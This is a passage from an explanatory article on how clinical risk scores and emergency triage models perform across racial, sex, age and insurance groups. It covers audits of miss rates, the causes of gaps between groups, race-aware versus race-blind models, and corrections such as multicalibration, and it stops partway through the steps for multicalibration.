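Scotland has used a risk score on a far larger scale, but to guide care before people arrive at an emergency department. Every month, Public Health Scotland uses hospital records and prescriptions to calculate SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) for about 80% of the population. The score estimates each person's risk of an emergency admission in the coming year, and family doctors use it to decide who might benefit from preventive care. A person the score misses may therefore go without a review by their doctor, rather than without an early bed.

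*Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) examined the scores of 4.3 million people, counting deaths as well as emergency admissions. Calibration was reasonably good in most groups, but error rates varied widely by age, sex, deprivation and place of residence.

Their "false negative rate" is the share of *unflagged* people who had the event, while the usual miss rate is the share of people *with the event* who were unflagged. The two rates can rank groups in opposite orders. Suppose 200 of 1,000 older people have an emergency admission, and the score flags 100 of them and 100 people who have no admission. Among 1,000 younger people, 50 have an emergency admission, and the score flags five of them and five people who have no admission. The first rate is higher for older people (12.5% versus 4.5%), but the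 usual miss rate is higher for younger people (90% versus 50%).

| | Older people | Younger people |
|---|---|---|
| Usual miss rate | 100 of 200 (50%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Share of unflagged people with the event | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 45 of 990 (4.5%) |

By the measure that Thoma and colleagues used, people over 65 did worse than those under 25. For a family doctor, this means that a low score is less reassuring in an older patient than in a young one. This is compatible with the Dutch results, in which older patients had the lowest miss rates.

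Flags were more often wrong for people under 25, people in the least deprived areas and people in the countryside or on islands. Accidents, self-harm and other external causes were overrepresented among people who scored below 10% but still had an emergency admission or died, especially among men, young people and people in the most deprived areas. Many such events are hard to predict from past medical records.

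The results by ethnicity are much less reliable. Ethnicity was missing for 11.5% of people, whose average age was 62, compared with about 40 for everyone else. In addition, 22% of the population are recorded as non-white, well above the share in Scotland's census.

Thoma and colleagues argue against changing SPARRA to equalise its error rates, because this would make it less accurate overall with no obvious benefit to public health. Good calibration supports their position if doctors only want to find the people at highest risk. But they didn't examine what doctors did with the scores, so their results don't show whether preventive care reached some groups less often than others.

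### Error rates from the main audits

SPARRA is not in the table because its published error rates use different definitions. The Montreal base rates and the German false alarm rates are calculated from the other figures in those studies. Dave and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, so their rows don't show how a single model performs across groups.

| Study | Outcome | Group | Base rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
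|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Wait of 30 minutes or more | White | 44% | 24% | 25% |
| | | Black | 47% | 24% | 26% |
| | | Hispanic | 54% | 15% | 38% |
| | | Insured | 46% | 23% | 26% |
| | | Uninsured | 52% | 17% | 35% |
| | | Men | 44% | 24% | 26% |
| | | Women | 53% | 18% | 33% |
| Van Der Haas and colleagues | Admission | 18–27 | 16% | 54% | 9% |
| | | 28–37 | 22% | 54% | 11% |
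| | | 38–47 | 24% | 41% | 15% |
| | | 48–57 | 33% | 29% | 22% |
| | | 58–67 | 42% | 18% | 30% |
| | | 68–77 | 52% | 13% | 38% |
| | | 78–87 | 57% | 10% | 39% |
| | | 88 and over | 60% | 9% | 37% |
| Dave and colleagues | Admission | Men | 19% | 54% | 7% |
| | | Women | 16% | 43% | 9% |
| | | 18–39 | 8% | 64% | 4% |
| | | 40–64 | 15% | 70% | 3% |
| | | 65 and over | 31% | 20% | 35% |
| Roller and colleagues | Red triage level | Men | 1.8% | 13% | 4% |
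| | | Women | 1.0% | 15% | 4% |
| | | Under 18 | 1.9% | 22% | 3% |
| | | Over 85 | 0.9% | 12% | 4% |

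## Why miss rates differ between groups

A model can miss a larger share of one group because it handles those patients badly, or because they are harder to tell apart from patients who will go home. The Dutch admission model missed far more admissions among young adults than among the very old, but that doesn't show whether a better model could have closed the gap. Four causes can produce a gap like this:

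- **Base rates:** one group has the event less often.
- **Symptoms and illnesses:** the groups arrive with different problems, and some problems are harder to judge at triage.
- **Links between findings and outcomes:** the same finding, such as a triage level of 3, means a higher risk in one group than in another.
- **Completeness of records:** the hospital knows less about one group's medical history.

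Miss rates differ between groups for several overlapping reasons. One is a lower base rate, which a group often has because its patients are younger or less ill. Incomplete records can also contribute. If doctors often fail to record heart failure in one group, its absence from a record is weaker evidence that a patient in that group doesn't have it. Biased labels are a separate problem because they distort the measured gap in miss rates.

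### What the best possible model would do

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) asked how a model would perform if it made the best possible use of its inputs. They considered several ways groups can differ, and in none of them was the best model guaranteed to perform equally well for every group. More data wouldn't change this, even if it represented every group properly. A gap in miss rates is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model.

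Their analysis also shows that a lower base rate doesn't always raise the miss rate. Suppose that appendicitis is rarer in one group but looks the same at triage in both. A model that doesn't use the patient's group will miss the same share of appendicitis patients in each group, but its precision will be lower and its scores too high in the group where appendicitis is rarer. The miss rate does rise if the base rate is lower because fewer patients arrive looking very ill, as in group B of the invented admission model.

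In that example, half of group A but only a quarter of group B looked very ill, and the model missed 25% of admissions in group A and 50% in group B. Pfohl and colleagues test whether the mix of patients explains such a gap by reweighting the whole test population to match one group's mix. If a quarter of all the patients in the example looked very ill, as in group B, the overall miss rate would be 50%, the same as group B's, so the mix explains the whole gap.

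If 30% of the group B patients who look fairly well needed admission, instead of 20%, group B's miss rate would be 60%. Giving group A the same mix of patients as group B would raise its miss rate only to 50%, so the other ten percentage points come from a difference between the groups in how findings relate to outcome. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the same idea to split a fall in performance into a part due to the mix of patients and a part due to changes in how findings relate to outcome.

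The main cause of an accuracy gap varies from case to case. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), a hospital readmission model's accuracy fell from 70% among general patients to 53% among patients with heart failure, mainly because the mix of patients differed. The accuracy of a model predicting health insurance coverage fell from 84% to 66% between two US states, mainly because the links between the model's inputs and coverage differed. Income contributed most to that difference, perhaps because the same income buys less in one state than the other.

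Even if the mix of patients fully explains a gap, a flaw in the model may still contribute to it. Suppose the invented model ignores blood pressure, which would have identified half of the patients who look fairly well but need admission. Using it would cut the miss rate from 25% to 12.5% in group A and from 50% to 25% in group B. The reweighting test can't detect this flaw, because the model performs equally badly on such patients in both groups, and group B's miss rate is higher only because it has more of them. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters because a developer could use differences between patients to excuse a poor model.

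### Twenty-six groups at one Boston hospital

Movva and colleagues looked for these causes in the Boston emergency records, using 418,000 visits by 201,000 adults. Patients could describe their race broadly, such as Asian, or more specifically, such as Chinese or Korean, which gave 26 fine-grained groups within four broad ones: White, Black, Hispanic and Asian. Patients who gave only a broad category formed separate groups, and they made 92% of the visits by White patients and 83% of the visits by Black patients.

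The team tested five scores. The National Early Warning Score and the Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score are existing point scores based on vital signs and age. The other three were machine learning models, which separately predicted admission, critical outcomes and return within 72 hours. The team measured miss rates, false alarm rates, the AUROC and the *area under the precision-recall curve*, which summarises precision across all thresholds.

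Three outcomes and four measures gave 12 comparisons for the machine learning models. In 9 of the 12, performance varied more between the fine-grained groups within a broad group than between the broad groups, sometimes more than twice as much. An audit that compares only White, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients would not show most of this variation.

Some of the variation is probably chance, because small groups give noisier results. Movva and colleagues checked this by shrinking the broad groups until they were as small, on average, as the fine-grained ones, and the pattern held. But a few very large groups raise that average to about 15,000 visits, and half of the fine-grained groups have fewer than 1,600. The significance tests are more convincing. For admission, every broad group contained at least one fine-grained group whose miss rate differed significantly from the broad group's.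 For critical outcomes, only the White group did.

#### Base rates and illnesses

Base rates explain much of the pattern. Across the 26 groups, they correlated with precision-recall performance, false alarm rates and miss rates. The correlations had strengths of 0.56 to 0.88, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

The hospital admitted Brazilian patients, whom the database counts as White, less often than White patients as a whole. The model missed a larger share of the Brazilian patients who were admitted and raised false alarms for a smaller share of those who weren't. Movva and colleagues attribute this to the model underestimating Brazilian patients' risk, but the error rates alone don't show that. Accurate scores would give the same result if fewer Brazilian patients looked very ill on arrival.

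Diagnoses differed within the broad racial and ethnic groups, which makes this plausible. The database counts both Brazilian and Russian patients as White. The only diagnosis significantly more common among Brazilian patients than among other White patients was injury in a motorcycle crash, while Russian patients had heart failure 2.7 times as often as other White patients. The other broad groups had similar contrasts. For example, hypothyroidism was about three times as common among Indian patients as among other Asian patients, and hepatitis C was about three times as common among Puerto Rican patients as among other Hispanic patients.

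Differences in base rates and illnesses can't fully explain the gaps in miss rates, though. The AUROC also varied significantly between some groups, and it didn't correlate with base rates. In addition, the scores were less well calibrated for some fine-grained groups than for the broad groups that contained them. A different mix of patients wouldn't cause this if the model used its inputs perfectly.

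### When a triage level means different things

Movva and colleagues then tested whether the links between findings and outcomes differ between fine-grained groups. Within each broad group, they compared a model that gave each finding the same weight for everyone with one that let the weights differ between fine-grained groups. The second model fitted significantly better for admission and for critical outcomes in all four broad groups.

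This comparison is unreliable for the smallest groups. Korean patients made 774 visits, which would include about 46 critical outcomes at the average rate, too few to estimate dozens of separate weights. The team also tested one finding at a time, which is more reliable because it adds only one weight per group.

The nurse's triage level was one of the findings whose weight varied. Its weight in predicting critical outcomes differed within the White, Black and Asian groups, but not significantly within the Hispanic group. If nurses judged the risk of deterioration consistently, the weight would be the same in every group. Movva and colleagues suggest that the levels may suit some groups of patients better than others. Their test doesn't show whose risk the nurses underestimated, but the Kaiser study found that nurses undertriaged Black patients more often than White patients.

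A model that takes the nurse's triage level as an input can repeat the very mistakes the hospital may have bought it to catch. Suppose that level 3 patients have a 4% risk of a critical outcome in one group and an 8% risk in another, because nurses more often underestimate the second group's urgency. If the second group makes up a tenth of the patients and nothing else in the record distinguishes them, the model will give all level 3 patients a score of about 4.4%. With a threshold of 6%, it will flag none of them, even though the second group's risk is above the threshold.

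For admission, the weight of the triage level didn't vary significantly within any of the four broad groups. This may be because doctors consider the level when deciding whom to admit. Admissions would then follow the level even where it was wrong, and an admission model could look accurate while relying on incorrect triage levels.

At the children's hospital in Boston, admission rates did differ by race within a triage level. Coggan and colleagues examined how their admission model used triage level, its most important input. A less urgent level lowered the predicted chance of admission more for Black and Hispanic children than for White children, while an urgent level raised it more for White children. The model could learn these differences because race was one of its inputs.

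A developer can avoid the problem by leaving out the triage level, as TriageGO does. But TriageGO relies instead on patients' lists of medical problems, which are often incomplete.

### Missing entries in problem lists

Clinicians enter a patient's conditions in the problem list of the electronic record. In the data that TriageGO uses, a condition nobody recorded looks the same as one the patient doesn't have. Teeple and colleagues studied whether this contributes to racial gaps, using 61,782 visits by Black and White adults to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 2016 and 2017. Their model was patterned on TriageGO but wasn't the exact version in use.

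The model was trained on problem lists as they stood at triage, then run twice on the same test patients. The first run used the triage lists, and the second used the lists at the end of the visit, including any hospital stay, so entries staff had added by then stood in for those missing at triage. The threshold for predicting admission was 20%.

| Admission model | Black patients | White patients |
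|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, list at triage | 41.7% | 38.5% |
| Miss rate, list at end of visit | 27.3% | 22.6% |
| False alarm rate, list at triage | 19.9% | 26.4% |
| False alarm rate, list at end of visit | 22.6% | 31.6% |

Fuller lists reduced the miss rate for both groups, but the gap between them grew from 3.1 to 4.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Either way, the missing entries explained none of the original gap. For critical outcomes, the model missed 67% of Black patients and 70% of White patients at first, and 58% of both with the fuller lists. Teeple and colleagues conclude that missing entries are unlikely to cause large racial gaps in this model.

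Different base rates are a better explanation for the gap in missed admissions between Black and White patients. The published accuracy figures imply that about 15% of Black patients' visits and 25% of White patients' visits ended in admission. A group with a lower base rate usually has more misses and fewer false alarms, as Black patients did here. A shortage of training data is an unlikely cause, because Black patients made 72% of the visits.

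The study probably overstates how much complete records would improve the predictions. Some conditions begin after triage, so nobody could have recorded them earlier. Teeple and colleagues repeated the analysis without updating the entries for sepsis and acute kidney injury, which can develop in hospital, and the results hardly changed. But admitted patients also stay longer, which gives doctors more time to add conditions to their lists. A list that grew during the visit is therefore partly a sign of admission, which is the outcome the model predicts.

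The study could also underestimate the effect on the racial gap, because it can't fill in conditions that staff never recorded. At triage, the list of conditions was empty in about 36% of visits in each group. By the end of the visit, it was still empty for 24% of Black patients' visits and 20% of White patients' visits. Black patients were more likely to leave without being seen and more likely to go home from the emergency department, so staff had fewer chances to complete their lists. Some Black patients may instead have had fewer conditions to record.

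Missing laboratory results cause a similar problem, because developers often assume they would have been normal. *Potential source of bias in AI models*, a study of blood tests in intensive care, warns that this assumption probably introduces bias. *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* (Teeple, 2023) compared several ways of handling missing laboratory results in a model that predicts deaths to guide palliative care. None removed the racial disparities, and marking results as missing produced the largest ones, which would have directed more palliative care to White patients.

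### Matching the remedy to the cause

Developers often respond to a gap in miss rates by collecting more records from the group with the higher rate, but this works for only some causes of the gap.

| Cause | Remedy | Do more records from the group help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower base rate | Inputs that better separate patients who need care from those who don't, or a lower threshold | Not much |
| Different symptoms and illnesses | Inputs that matter for those illnesses, and more examples of them | Yes, if the illnesses are rare in the training data |
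| Different links | More consistent measurement, or weights that can differ between groups | Only if the model can learn separate weights |
| Incomplete records | Asking patients about their history, or getting records from other hospitals | No, if the new records have the same gaps |

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) explains these differences statistically by splitting a model's errors into three parts. *Variance* comes from training on a limited sample, *bias* from a type of model that can't represent the true pattern, and *noise* from things the inputs don't capture. Training on more patients reduces the variance but not the noise. For example, if pulse and temperature can't distinguish a young patient with early appendicitis from one with a stomach bug, data from a million more such patients won't help, but adding a blood test to the inputs might.

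In the Boston study, Movva and colleagues found no significant correlation between a group's size and any of the four performance measures for admission and critical outcomes. For return visits, two of the four measures did correlate with group size. The models reached their best performance with only about 30% of the data. But with only 26 groups, a weak relationship would be hard to detect. The models also gave each finding the same weight for everyone, so they couldn't have used data from extra Korean patients, for example, to learn what a triage level means for Korean patients. A model with separate weights for each group could learn this, but it would need data from many more Korean patients.

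If the groups differ only in their illnesses, extra records from other patients with the same illness would be just as useful as records from the group with the high miss rate, because the findings mean the same thing for everyone. This could help small groups for whom a single hospital will never have enough data.

When an input relates to the outcome differently across groups, the problem is harder to fix because the right remedy depends on the cause. If nurses underestimate one group's urgency, better triage would help those patients directly and improve the model's input. If the cause is incomplete records, a model can partly compensate by using race. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied a model for colorectal cancer in which the quality of the recorded family history varied by race. Adjusting for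 race improved the predictions and put more Black participants in the high-risk group. But the adjustment only corrects the average and can't identify which patients have an unrecorded family history.

Adding a fixed amount to every score in a group is even easier, and it would lower that group's miss rate. But Movva and colleagues point out that it leaves the group's AUROC unchanged, so the model gets no better at ranking those patients by risk.

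The wrong remedy can also harm other patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) updated a model for insurance coverage that had become less accurate for some subgroups. An update aimed at the diagnosed cause worked better than general updates, which made predictions worse for other subgroups. *CIPHER* (2026) argues that adding more artificial chest X-rays to the training data isn't enough because gaps between groups have different causes. Neither study concerns emergency triage, and nobody has yet tested each remedy on an admission model against the cause it is meant to fix.

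## Whether a model should be given race, sex or insurance

When the same finding means different things in different groups, a developer can give the model each patient's race so that it scores the groups differently. A model that uses race as an input is *race-aware*, and one that doesn't is *race-blind*. Researchers disagree about which is fairer, in large part because some trust the label more than others do.

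Suppose that some emergency patients have identical records apart from race. Three quarters are White and a quarter are Black. In the past, staff admitted 60% of White patients like these and 48% of Black patients like these. A race-aware model would give the two groups scores of 60% and 48%, and a race-blind model would give everyone the average, 57%. With a threshold of 50%, the race-blind model would flag all of these patients, and the race-aware model would flag only the White ones.

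If the Black patients needed admission less often, for reasons missing from the records, the race-aware scores are right. But if 60% of both groups needed a bed, the race-aware model reproduces the hospital's under-admission of Black patients, and 57% is much closer to their actual need. The hospital's records would look the same in both cases.

It could also be that only part of the 12-point gap reflects a real difference in need. If staff admitted the right share of White patients, adding race makes the scores more accurate overall only when that part is more than half. At exactly half, 54% of the Black patients would need a bed. The race-blind score would be three points off for everyone, an average squared error of 9. The race-aware score would be right for White patients and six points off for the quarter who are Black, so its average squared error would also be 9 (36 divided by 4).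 The break-even point is half whatever share of the patients are Black.

Leaving race out of a model is also an assumption. In the example, it moves Black patients' scores three quarters of the way to the White admission rate, only because three quarters of the patients are White. In *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) calculate that using the current race-blind formula for healthy lung function amounts to assuming that 62% of the gap between Black and White adults came from harmful exposures, such as pollution.

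### When the label is a disease

Medical societies have recently moved towards race-blind formulas, most famously for kidney function. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the old kidney formula raised Black patients' estimated function by about 16%, which delayed their diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. By May 2026, societies had also removed race from formulas for lung function, heart disease risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that two societies refused to remove race from calculators for chest surgery and osteoporotic fractures, because they thought the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients.

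The economist Charles Manski and his co-authors have questioned the reasons for removing race. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) restates their argument that a prediction needs only a statistical association, and that it therefore doesn't matter that race is a social category or that nobody knows why it is associated with a disease.

The strongest recent evidence for this side comes from breast cancer screening. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, compared race-aware and race-blind versions of a model that predicts advanced cancer, using data on 931,186 women. Doctors can offer more frequent screening or extra scans to women the model puts at intermediate or high risk.

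Among women screened every year, the race-blind version predicted 39% fewer advanced cancers than Black women had and 28% more than Asian women had. The race-aware version classified 75.3% of the Black women with advanced cancer as intermediate or high risk, compared with only 47.5% for the race-blind version. The overall AUROC hardly differed, at 0.682 with race and 0.677 without.

This is good evidence because the label is whether a woman has cancer, which doesn't depend on a doctor's decision, although doctors can find a cancer late. But the race-aware model caught only 6.1% of advanced cancers in Asian women, compared with 16.7% for the race-blind model. Adding race therefore widened the gap in miss rates between Black and Asian women from about 31 percentage points to 69. Someone who wants equal miss rates would have to object to the race-aware model, even though it finds many more cancers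 in Black women, who have them most often.

The colorectal cancer study by Zink and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Black participants' family histories were less complete, and a reported family history raised White participants' odds of the disease by 74% but made almost no difference to Black participants' odds. Black people were 69% of the participants, but 66.1% of the higher-risk half under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the race-aware one. Zink and colleagues accept that including race might not help, or might widen disparities, when a model is trained on a biased label.

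### When the label is a decision to admit

*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test in emergency care of giving a model the patient's race. It compares two neural networks that predict admission, using 376,211 visits from the Boston database, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Both networks used age, sex, time and mode of arrival, vital signs, triage level and main complaint, but only one also used race.

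Neural networks start from random weights, so two identical ones can make somewhat different predictions after training. To avoid mistaking this variation for an effect of race, the researchers gave both networks the same starting weights, apart from the extra ones for race, and trained them on the same batches of visits in each run. They did 50 runs and averaged the predictions.

Adding race to the model raised its overall AUROC only from 0.838 to 0.839 and left accuracy at 76.8%. But sensitivity, the share of admitted patients the model flagged, fell from 53.5% to 43.2% for Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% for Hispanic patients. It fell by three to four points for Asian patients and those in the "Other" category, and rose from 64.7% to 65.4% for White patients.

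The counts and precision in this table follow from the published admission rates, sensitivity and specificity.

| Per 1,000 patients | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 435 | 284 | 251 |
| Missed, race-blind | 154 | 132 | 128 |
| Missed, race-aware | 150 | 161 | 153 |
| False alarms, race-blind | 97 | 82 | 76 |
| False alarms, race-aware | 101 | 51 | 43 |
| Precision, race-blind | 74% | 65% | 62% |
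| Precision, race-aware | 74% | 71% | 69% |
| Average change in score from adding race | +1.9 points | −3.1 points | −5.0 points |

Adding race narrowed the gap in precision between White and Black patients from about 10 points to 3 but doubled the gap in miss rates from 11 points to 22. We expect some such trade-off from the impossibility result, because the groups' base rates differ so much.

A small average change in score had a large effect because many patients were close to the threshold. The race-aware model flagged about 60 fewer of every 1,000 Black patients, a quarter of those it would otherwise have flagged. Roughly half of these 60 were admitted, so the model missed 29 more admissions but raised 31 fewer false alarms, which is why accuracy didn't change. A hospital that considers a miss worse than a false alarm would see this change as a clear loss.

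The paper's abstract gives different changes in score: +3.2 points for White patients, −1.5 for Black patients and −3.0 for Hispanic patients. These come from a second analysis, in which the researchers randomly duplicated visits until every group was as large as the White one. White patients then made up a fifth of the data, so the race-blind average was further from their admission rate and closer to the other groups'. When the researchers shuffled the race labels in this rebalanced data, the changes nearly disappeared, which confirms that the model was responding to race.

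Licoppe and colleagues call the changes in the original data large for White, Black and Hispanic patients, based on an effect size that divides each change by a standard deviation. But their figures imply standard deviations of only about two to four points, and patients' scores must vary much more than that. "Large" seems to mean that the change was consistent. The number of extra missed patients is a better measure of its importance.

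#### What the Boston result says about bias

Like the matched comparison by Coggan and colleagues, the result shows that the hospital admitted Black and Hispanic patients less often than White patients with similar triage records, but it does not show why. Under-admission and unrecorded differences in illness would both make a race-aware model behave this way. The breast cancer model missed more Asian women once it used race, even though doctors do not decide who gets cancer.

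The gain in precision is just as hard to interpret, because it also depends on the admission label. If doctors wrongly sent some Black patients home, some of the 31 "false alarms" that the race-aware model avoided were correct warnings.

Part of the increase in misses also comes from keeping the same threshold. The race-aware model flagged about 5% fewer patients overall, so a hospital could lower its threshold and catch some of the missed patients without flagging more patients than the model without race did. That would reverse only part of the increase for Black patients, because most of it comes from the change in their ranking relative to White patients.

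The race-blind model isn't a neutral standard either. It missed 46% of admitted Black patients and 35% of admitted White patients, and it used the nurses' triage levels, which may understate Black patients' urgency. Licoppe and colleagues recommend testing the effect of race before including it in a clinical prediction model, and suggest that race may be better suited to auditing a model than to making predictions. That seems right for admission models, because adding race barely improved accuracy and risks copying past under-admission.

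### When more information makes a model worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved that adding an input can make a model predict the true outcome less well when the model is trained on a stand-in for that outcome. Developers often assume that an extra input can only help, because a model can ignore it if it is useless. But suppose that, among people whose other inputs are the same, the extra input is associated with the recorded label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Then, provided the extra input shifts the prediction linearly, a model trained on the recorded label predicts the true outcome better without it.

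Leaving Z out also helps if Z has no association with Y, as with the invented patients who were equally ill but unequally admitted. If the label differs from the truth only by random errors unrelated to the inputs, the usual advice to give the model more information holds.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on data that Obermeyer and colleagues released from their study of the program that predicted medical costs. They trained two models to predict future costs, one on 150 inputs, including race, sex, age, past costs and current health, and the other on only the 128 measures of current health. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients, however many places the care programme had.

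The smaller model also left out past costs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of race. Past costs may well have caused most of the harm, since they carry the same bias as the label. The theorem is also hard to apply, because a developer who could measure how race relates to true need would probably train the model to predict need instead.

### How much the choice matters to patients

Better calibration doesn't always change what happens to patients. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) studied about 18,000 American adults and found that a race-blind model based on age and body mass index was badly calibrated. About 2% of Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes. Yet with a screening threshold of 1.5%, race-aware and race-blind models gave the same recommendation for 84% of Asian patients, 93%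 of White patients, 96% of Hispanic patients and 97% of Black patients.

The patients whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where the benefit of screening roughly equals its cost, so they had little to gain or lose. If a screening visit costs $100, the race-aware model is worth about $1.50 per person. Coots and colleagues conclude that this gain may not justify using race if doing so reduces patients' trust.

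They warn that scarcity changes the result. If there were only enough money to screen the riskiest half of Americans, many people just below the cutoff would have benefited from screening, and the race-aware model would be worth about ten times as much to racial minorities. Early beds are also scarce, so whether a model includes race probably matters more in a crowded emergency department. But this is a reason to include race only if the label is sound, because scarcity also increases the harm from a race-aware model with a biased label.

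*Predictably unequal*, by Paulus and Kent, draws an ethical distinction between using race to help a patient choose between treatments and using it to move people up or down a scale where one end is plainly better, as in allocating donor organs. A prediction that helps a woman decide how often to have a mammogram is an example of the first use, while a list of patients waiting for beds falls under the second because everyone would rather be higher on it.

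### Replacing race with what it stands for

A model that isn't given race can still pick it up from other inputs, such as language or neighbourhood. Adibi and Sadatsafavi cite work in which AI models identified patients' race from chest X-rays, where people can see no sign of it.

*Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) suggests a compromise between including and excluding race for models that add up a separate contribution from each input. The developer trains the model with race, then sets race's contribution to zero before anyone uses the model. During training, race's contribution can account for differences between groups, so the model is less likely to use another input as a substitute for race. However, the method can't correct a biased input, such as a triage level that understates some patients' urgency.

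Another option is to replace race with measures of whatever it was standing in for. The American Heart Association did this when it took race out of its heart risk formula. According to *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*, the formula now includes kidney disease, the severity of diabetes and an index of social deprivation.

UTICalc is an example closer to emergency care. Doctors use it to estimate the chance that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection, which helps them decide whether to take a urine sample by catheter, an uncomfortable procedure. The 2018 version used race. In 2022, its developers replaced race with whether the fever had lasted at least 48 hours and whether the child had had a urinary tract infection before.

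Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*. The gap in sensitivity between Black children and other children fell from 44 percentage points to 14, while overall sensitivity and specificity stayed about the same. Of 112 Black children in the test data, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Of 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

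The researchers then estimated the children's outcomes and found no significant difference between the versions, either overall or in the gap between groups. They take this as a warning that equal miss rates needn't mean better outcomes. But they measured outcomes by the cost of visits, catheters and antibiotics and left out pain and the harm of a late diagnosis, so their method could easily overlook what matters most to a child whose diagnosis is missed. The test data were also so small that both sensitivity gaps are very uncertain.

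In UTICalc, two questions to a parent replaced race with no visible loss of accuracy, so a developer should probably still try a similar replacement first. Nobody knows which questions would work for an admission model, where the gap may come from doctors' decisions as well as patients' health.

### Switching the label in Fort Worth

A *counterfactual test* changes only a patient's stated race, sex or insurance and checks whether the model's output changes. Wang and colleagues ran four such tests on their waiting-time model, relabelling Hispanic patients as White, Black patients as White, women as men, and uninsured patients as insured. The miss rate was 21% before the changes and after each one.

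The paper nevertheless describes the miss rates as improved for all three traits, which the published figures don't support. If the figures cover all the test visits, the miss rates didn't change. If they cover only the patients whose label the researchers switched, the miss rate rose from 18% to 21% for women, from 15% to 21% for Hispanic patients and from 17% to 21% for uninsured patients, and fell only for Black patients.

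The miss rate could stay steady even if the model uses these traits, because some patients could gain a flag while others lose one. Counting the patients whose flag changed would be a better test. The records with switched traits are also somewhat unrealistic. A Hispanic patient relabelled as White might still have Spanish as the recorded language, and 56% of Spanish speakers had a long wait, compared with 47% of English speakers. Language, mode of arrival and access to a family doctor may already have given the model most of the information that race would have added.

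### Sex

Sex is easier to justify as an input than race, because it changes which illnesses a patient can have. Lower abdominal pain in a young woman, for example, could be a sign of an ectopic pregnancy. Both versions of UTICalc put girls and uncircumcised boys in a separate risk group, and TriageGO uses sex but not race.

The problem with the admission label remains, however. Men in Boston had higher odds of admission than women with similar records, and studies of triage disagree about whether staff underestimate women's needs. A model given sex could learn both a real difference in illness and a habit of admitting men more readily. Licoppe and colleagues kept sex in both of their networks, so their results can't show the effect of including it. The same paired design, with sex in only one network, would show how many more women a model misses when it uses sex. A developer could also let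 sex affect the score only for complaints where there is a medical reason, instead of lowering every woman's score by the same amount.

### Insurance

Insurance can affect admission through payment, even when two patients are equally ill. HCPLive, a medical news site, reported on a study by Venkatesh and colleagues of 215,028 emergency visits by lung patients to 160 hospitals. Compared with privately insured patients, uninsured patients had 66% higher odds of being sent home and 2.4 times the odds of transfer to another hospital. Medicaid patients had about the same odds of being sent home as the privately insured, but higher odds of transfer.

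A patient transferred to another hospital is usually ill enough to need a bed, but the first hospital's records may count the visit as one without an admission. In national data from 2010 on conditions that often lead to transfer, *Admit or Transfer?* found that uninsured patients had 2.12 times the odds of transfer compared with privately insured patients. An admission model that is given insurance status and trained on records that don't count transfers as admissions could learn that some very ill uninsured patients don't need a bed. Counting transfers as admissions would fix this part of the problem with little effort.

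Using insurance as an input can also bring racial differences back into a race-blind model. Holzman, Aaron and colleagues (2025) report in *Interfacility Transfers from the Emergency Department for Non-contracted Insurance Status* that when a Mayo Clinic emergency department transferred patients because the hospital had no contract with their insurer, the transfers disproportionately affected minority patients.

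The best argument for including insurance is that it may help predict need. People without it may put off care until they are sicker. They may also have fewer recorded illnesses because they see doctors less, so an uninsured patient is probably, if anything, more ill than an insured patient with the same record. But the hospitals in the southeastern study admitted uninsured patients less often. If both are true, being uninsured is associated with greater need but with a lower chance of admission, which is the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that leaving out an input improves predictions of need when the input is associated with need and the label in opposite directions.

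The Boston database records insurance only for admitted patients, so a model given that field would learn that anyone with an entry was admitted. It would look almost perfect in testing but be useless at triage, when nobody yet knows who will be admitted.

Using insurance is easier to defend in a forecast of how many beds the wards will need tonight, because such a forecast is meant to predict what staff will do, including decisions that depend on payment. A hospital could include insurance in that forecast and leave it out of the scores used to decide which patient gets attention first.

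## Whether correcting a model reduces the number of missed patients

After choosing a model's inputs, a developer can adjust its scores or train it differently to reduce its errors for particular groups. In the most detailed test in emergency care, the best correction lowered the average group's miss rate by 17 per 1,000 admissions for adults and by 6 per 1,000 for children. These gains are small, and the miss rate includes only patients whom staff admitted. Some corrections fit the scores to past admission rates, which would probably make a model miss more patients in the groups the corrections are supposed to help.

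### Shifting scores until they fit every group

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced *multicalibration* in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). A score can be calibrated for Black patients and for women and still be wrong for Black women. Multicalibration requires it to be calibrated, within a set tolerance, for every group on a list, and the groups can overlap. For an admission model, the correction works like this:

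1. The developer lists the groups, divides the scores into ranges such as 10% to 20%, and sets a tolerance, for example one percentage point.
2. For every group and range, a program compares the average score with the share of patients whom staff admitted.
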